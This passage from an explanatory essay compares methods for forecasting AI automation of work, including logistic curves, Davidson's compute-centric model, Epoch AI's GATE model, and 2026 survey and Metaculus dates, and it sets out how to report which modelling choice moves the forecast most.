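The 2018 survey implies a doubling time of roughly five years, since going from 21.5 percent to 90 percent of tasks in 25 years takes about five doublings of the odds. A faster rate is also defensible. Mertens and colleagues found that success on text tasks rose from about 60 percent to more than 70 percent in five quarters, which means the odds of success were doubling about every two years or faster. Success on one kind of task isn't the same as the share of all tasks, but this finding gives a second rate to try.

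| Level to reach | Start at 45 percent, doubling in 5 years | Start at 12 percent, doubling in 5 years | Start at 45 percent, doubling in 2 years | Start at 12 percent, doubling in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.4 years | 14.4 years | 0.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 90 percent | 17.3 years | 30.2 years | 6.9 years | 12.1 years |
| 99 percent | 34.6 years | 47.5 years | 13.8 years | 19.0 years |

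With the faster doubling, the same disagreement about whether the starting point is 12 or 45 percent moves the date by only five years. For the 99 percent level, changing the rate moves the date by 21 to 29 years, much more than changing the starting point does. A better estimate of the rate would therefore be more useful for predicting when nearly all work will be automatable than a better estimate of the starting point.

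The rate may not stay constant either. The 2018 respondents' median answers imply a doubling time of about four years over the first decade, but about seven years between the 90 and 99 percent levels. They seem to have expected the last tasks to be unusually hard, and a logistic curve with a fixed doubling time doesn't account for that.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Some forecasters replace the logistic curve with a model of why the share rises. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) assumes that AI can do more tasks when developers train it with more computation or better algorithms. He combines the two into "effective compute", so doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts the same as doubling the computation.

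The share in Davidson's model is the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" perform. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the total amount people earned from doing it in 2020.

Readily automating a task is a much stricter standard than feasibility. Davidson thought that the AI of the time probably couldn't readily automate even 1 percent of cognitive tasks, while the median respondent in 2018 had said that 21.5 percent of all tasks were feasible to automate. On a logistic curve with five-year doubling, those two starting points are about 24 years apart, and much of that gap probably comes from the different definitions.

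Davidson's best guess is that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic calculations) with 2020 algorithms. He assumes that training one to do 20 percent of those tasks would take one ten-thousandth as many operations, and interpolates for the shares in between. His model simulates spending, hardware and algorithms year by year, with progress speeding up as AI takes over some of the work of AI research.

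The factor of 10,000, called the effective FLOP gap, largely determines how long it takes to get from 20 to 100 percent. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years if effective compute grew fivefold a year (log 10,000 / log 5), and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. The simulation's median is three years, according to the abstract on the website of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation.

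The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. Davidson suggests that it could be as small as tenfold, because human brains are only about three times as big as those of chimpanzees, which perhaps couldn't do even 20 percent of human tasks. But AI may be much better suited to some tasks than to others, so it could be able to do 20 percent of them long before it can do them all. He points out that people may have automated over 80 percent of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, by methods that didn't bring them close to automating everything.

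Davidson published his probabilities under several assumptions, after adjusting the model's results for things it omits. He warns that they are not robust.

| Time from 20 to 100 percent | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (10^36 FLOP) | 25 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
| Lower training requirement (about 10^31 FLOP) | 40 percent | 70 percent | 90 percent |
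| Main estimate, counting only tasks in AI research | 10 percent | 30 percent | 70 percent |

The model gives dates as well as these durations. With parameters drawn at random from Davidson's ranges, it gives a 10 percent chance that AI could automate all cognitive tasks by about 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2043 and an 80 percent chance by 2070.

A shorter transition to full automation can also mean a later one. Davidson found that, with the difficulty of full automation held fixed, shortening the transition from 20 to 100 percent automation by two years delays full automation by about three years. This is because AI reaches 20 percent later and so spends less time helping with research.

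The dates also depend on an assumption about the easiest tasks. The model extends the spacing of compute requirements between 20 and 100 percent to the tasks below 20 percent. If a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks by a factor of 1,000 but leaves the requirement for 20 percent unchanged, the model cuts the requirement for 5 percent by a factor of about 12. AI then reaches the 6 percent level, at which investors in the model start spending heavily, about two and a half years sooner, although the forecaster's new belief about the hardest tasks gives no reason to expect this.

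### Epoch AI's growth model

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI combines a similar account of AI progress with a model of the world economy. The automatable share f stays at an initial value, f₀, until effective compute C reaches a threshold. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and reaches 100 percent at T, the compute needed for full automation:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

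Here C₀ is the threshold, which equals T divided by the FLOP gap. If f₀ is 10 percent and the gap is 10,000, AI can do 55 percent of tasks when compute is 100 times the threshold.

The initial share matters much less in this formula than in the logistic curve. If the gap is 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, raising f₀ from 12 to 45 percent brings the 90 percent level forward by only about three months, compared with 13 years on the slower logistic curve, and doesn't change the date of full automation. This is because T is fixed, so a higher initial share leaves less to automate over the same range of compute. (In the complete model, a higher share would also change investment and so the growth of compute.) The effect of a disputed share on a timeline therefore depends on which curve the forecaster uses.

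Epoch AI sets f₀ so that the model's spending on compute matches the actual share of world output spent on computing, rather than taking it from expert ratings. Replacing f₀ with a high-risk share would put a count of workers where the model needs a share of tasks, and the model's compute spending would no longer match actual spending.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tested how economic growth in the model depends on the share of tasks that AI can do. With the default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent a year when AI can do about 50 to 70 percent. They also made the model less favourable to growth in three ways: AI developers underinvest because they can't capture all the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers can't move to other tasks. With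 all three changes, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

Another parameter, ρ, sets how much the remaining tasks hold back production, and its default is −0.65. At that value, if AI supplied unlimited labour for 30 percent of tasks and nobody changed jobs, the economy's effective labour would rise by about 73 percent. With ρ at −5, the most pessimistic value users can choose, the rise would be only 7 percent. Potlogea and Ho report that their simulations usually still show a large acceleration even with much tighter bottlenecks.

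That could mean the conclusion is robust, or that every version shares the same flaw. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They can't fully explain why the model's recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* mentions one unrealistic assumption, that AI without a body can replace people in every task, when in practice much work would need robots. The model is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting when a milestone will be reached.

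### The dates current in 2026

The best-known survey and forecasting dates cited in 2026 range from 2028 to 2098. The AI Impacts dates come from the survey described earlier, and the Forecasting Research Institute's come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The Metaculus dates are those displayed on 26 July 2026 on its public website, where anyone can make and revise forecasts.

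| Source and milestone | 50 percent date | Respondents | Collected | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | Published AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | From December 2024 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, FAOL: every occupation is fully automatable | 2098 | The same survey | From December 2024 | Feasibility, not adoption |
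| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI: AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Its expert panel and superforecasters | April and May 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100, in the judgement of most panelists |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI": one system passes a text Turing test, a language-reasoning test, a school mathematics exam and a hard video game | August 2028 | About 1,800 volunteers | Open to revision until July 2026 | None |
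| Metaculus, "first general AI system": one system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on knowledge and programming tests | October 2032 | About 1,900 volunteers | Open to revision until July 2026 | None |

The Institute's dates need converting before we compare them with the others. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, and 2050 is the 50 percent year only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and the overall 50 percent year is later. (This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

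Definitions could explain much of the 15-year gap between the Metaculus forecast of 2032 and the 2047 forecast from the Institute's superforecasters. A system could pass the four Metaculus tests and still be worse than a good lawyer or architect, so the Metaculus milestone should come first. The Metaculus milestone also includes some physical work, which the Institute excludes. We can't say how many of the 15 years are due to the definitions, but asking the same people both questions would show this.

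Different definitions can't explain why the Institute's date is later than the HLMI date. HLMI is the harder milestone, because machines that can do every task better than workers should also be able to do nearly all non-physical work very well. Yet AI researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2042, while the Institute's experts gave the easier milestone about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The Institute also asked its experts more than a year later, after further rapid progress, which should have made its date earlier.

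This looks like real disagreement between the two groups, though question format could have contributed. Answers to the two question formats differed by 17 years in 2023, so format alone could produce a gap of eight years or a little more between people who hold the same views. The much larger gap between HLMI and FAOL comes from the questions, not from a difference between the groups who answered them.

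### Finding and reporting the most influential choice

A forecaster who wants to use these results could go through the following steps.

1. Choose the milestone that matches the decision. A government planning for unemployment needs a forecast of adoption, while a laboratory planning safety tests needs a forecast of what AI can do.
2. Keep the raw answers, including "never" and "don't know", so that other people can code and combine them differently.
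3. List the defensible options for each choice before looking at the results, and run every combination.
4. Report the full range and the choice that moves the result most.
5. Compare the result with recent trends in what AI can do.

The number of combinations grows quickly in the third step. Two question formats, three types of curve and three combining rules already give 18 versions of a single HLMI date. A computer can produce them in minutes if the raw answers are available. Listing the options first stops the forecaster from dropping the ones that give unwelcome dates.

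A forecaster can find the most influential choice by switching one option at a time, under every combination of the other options, and recording how far the date moves. In the logistic illustration, the four versions put the 90 percent level between 7 and 30 years after the start. Switching the starting share moves the date by 5 or 13 years, an average of 9. Switching the doubling time moves it by 10 or 18 years, an average of 14, so the doubling time is more influential. Both effects vary a lot with the other option, so reporting the individual changes is better than reporting only the averages.

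The range from 7 to 30 years is the spread of forecasts across the four versions, not a confidence interval. The versions don't each have a 25 percent chance of being right, and a forecaster could widen the range by adding a more extreme version. Anyone who needs a probability has to judge how plausible each version is.

A fair summary of AI Impacts' 2023 survey might be that AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all human work by a date that ranged from 2040 to 2116, depending on how they were asked. The wording of the milestone had the largest effect, followed by the question format.

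Readers can narrow the range of forecasts by comparing it with trends in AI capabilities. If AI already does well on tasks that a forecast places decades away, that forecast should get less weight. But the trends come mostly from tasks that researchers can set and grade on a computer, so they are weaker evidence about nursing, plumbing or running a company.

### How much weight surveys deserve

People who give expert surveys substantial weight can point out that the alternatives also depend on expert judgement. The factor of 10,000 in Davidson's model is one researcher's best guess, whereas a survey combines the guesses of hundreds or thousands of people, so some of their errors cancel out. A broad survey also protects against self-selection, which can shift forecasts considerably, as the early dates from HLAI attendees show. Researchers have also revised their forecasts as AI improved, moving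 their HLMI date from 2060 to 2042 over three surveys.

Sceptics reply that a median year that moves by decades when the wording changes may reflect the questionnaire more than the future of AI. Expertise in building AI also doesn't guarantee skill in forecasting it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 157 experts four questions about the near future, such as whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021. Of these experts, 41 answered at least one question with 0 or 100 percent, which is rarely sensible for an uncertain event. Researchers' past forecasts have also erred in both directions, so no single correction would work.

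The objection about wording applies less to changes between surveys that ask the same questions. The overconfidence is also less of a concern because the 41 experts' median dates did not differ significantly from the others'.

The dispute depends largely on whether researchers know anything that the capability trends don't already show. If they only extrapolate public benchmark results, adding a survey to those trends counts the same evidence twice. The survey adds information if researchers know about obstacles that benchmarks miss, such as unreliability on long projects. Someone could test this by comparing researchers' past forecasts with simple extrapolations made at the same time, and checking which were more accurate for each kind of task.

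The weight given to each forecast can change the combined forecast a great deal. Suppose a survey gives a milestone a 20 percent chance by 2035 and a trend-based model gives it 60 percent. Their weighted average is 50 percent if the survey gets a quarter of the weight and 30 percent if it gets three quarters.

Trends seem to deserve most of the weight when forecasting the next few years of progress on tasks that people can already measure. Surveys deserve more weight for HLMI, which involves every kind of work and has no agreed test, mainly as a reason to keep the range of dates wide. A forecaster who is nearly certain that HLMI will arrive by 2030, or that it won't arrive this century, should be able to explain what thousands of researchers have missed. The surveys aren't precise enough to distinguish 2038 from 2042, so preferring one of those dates to the other doesn't require such an explanation.
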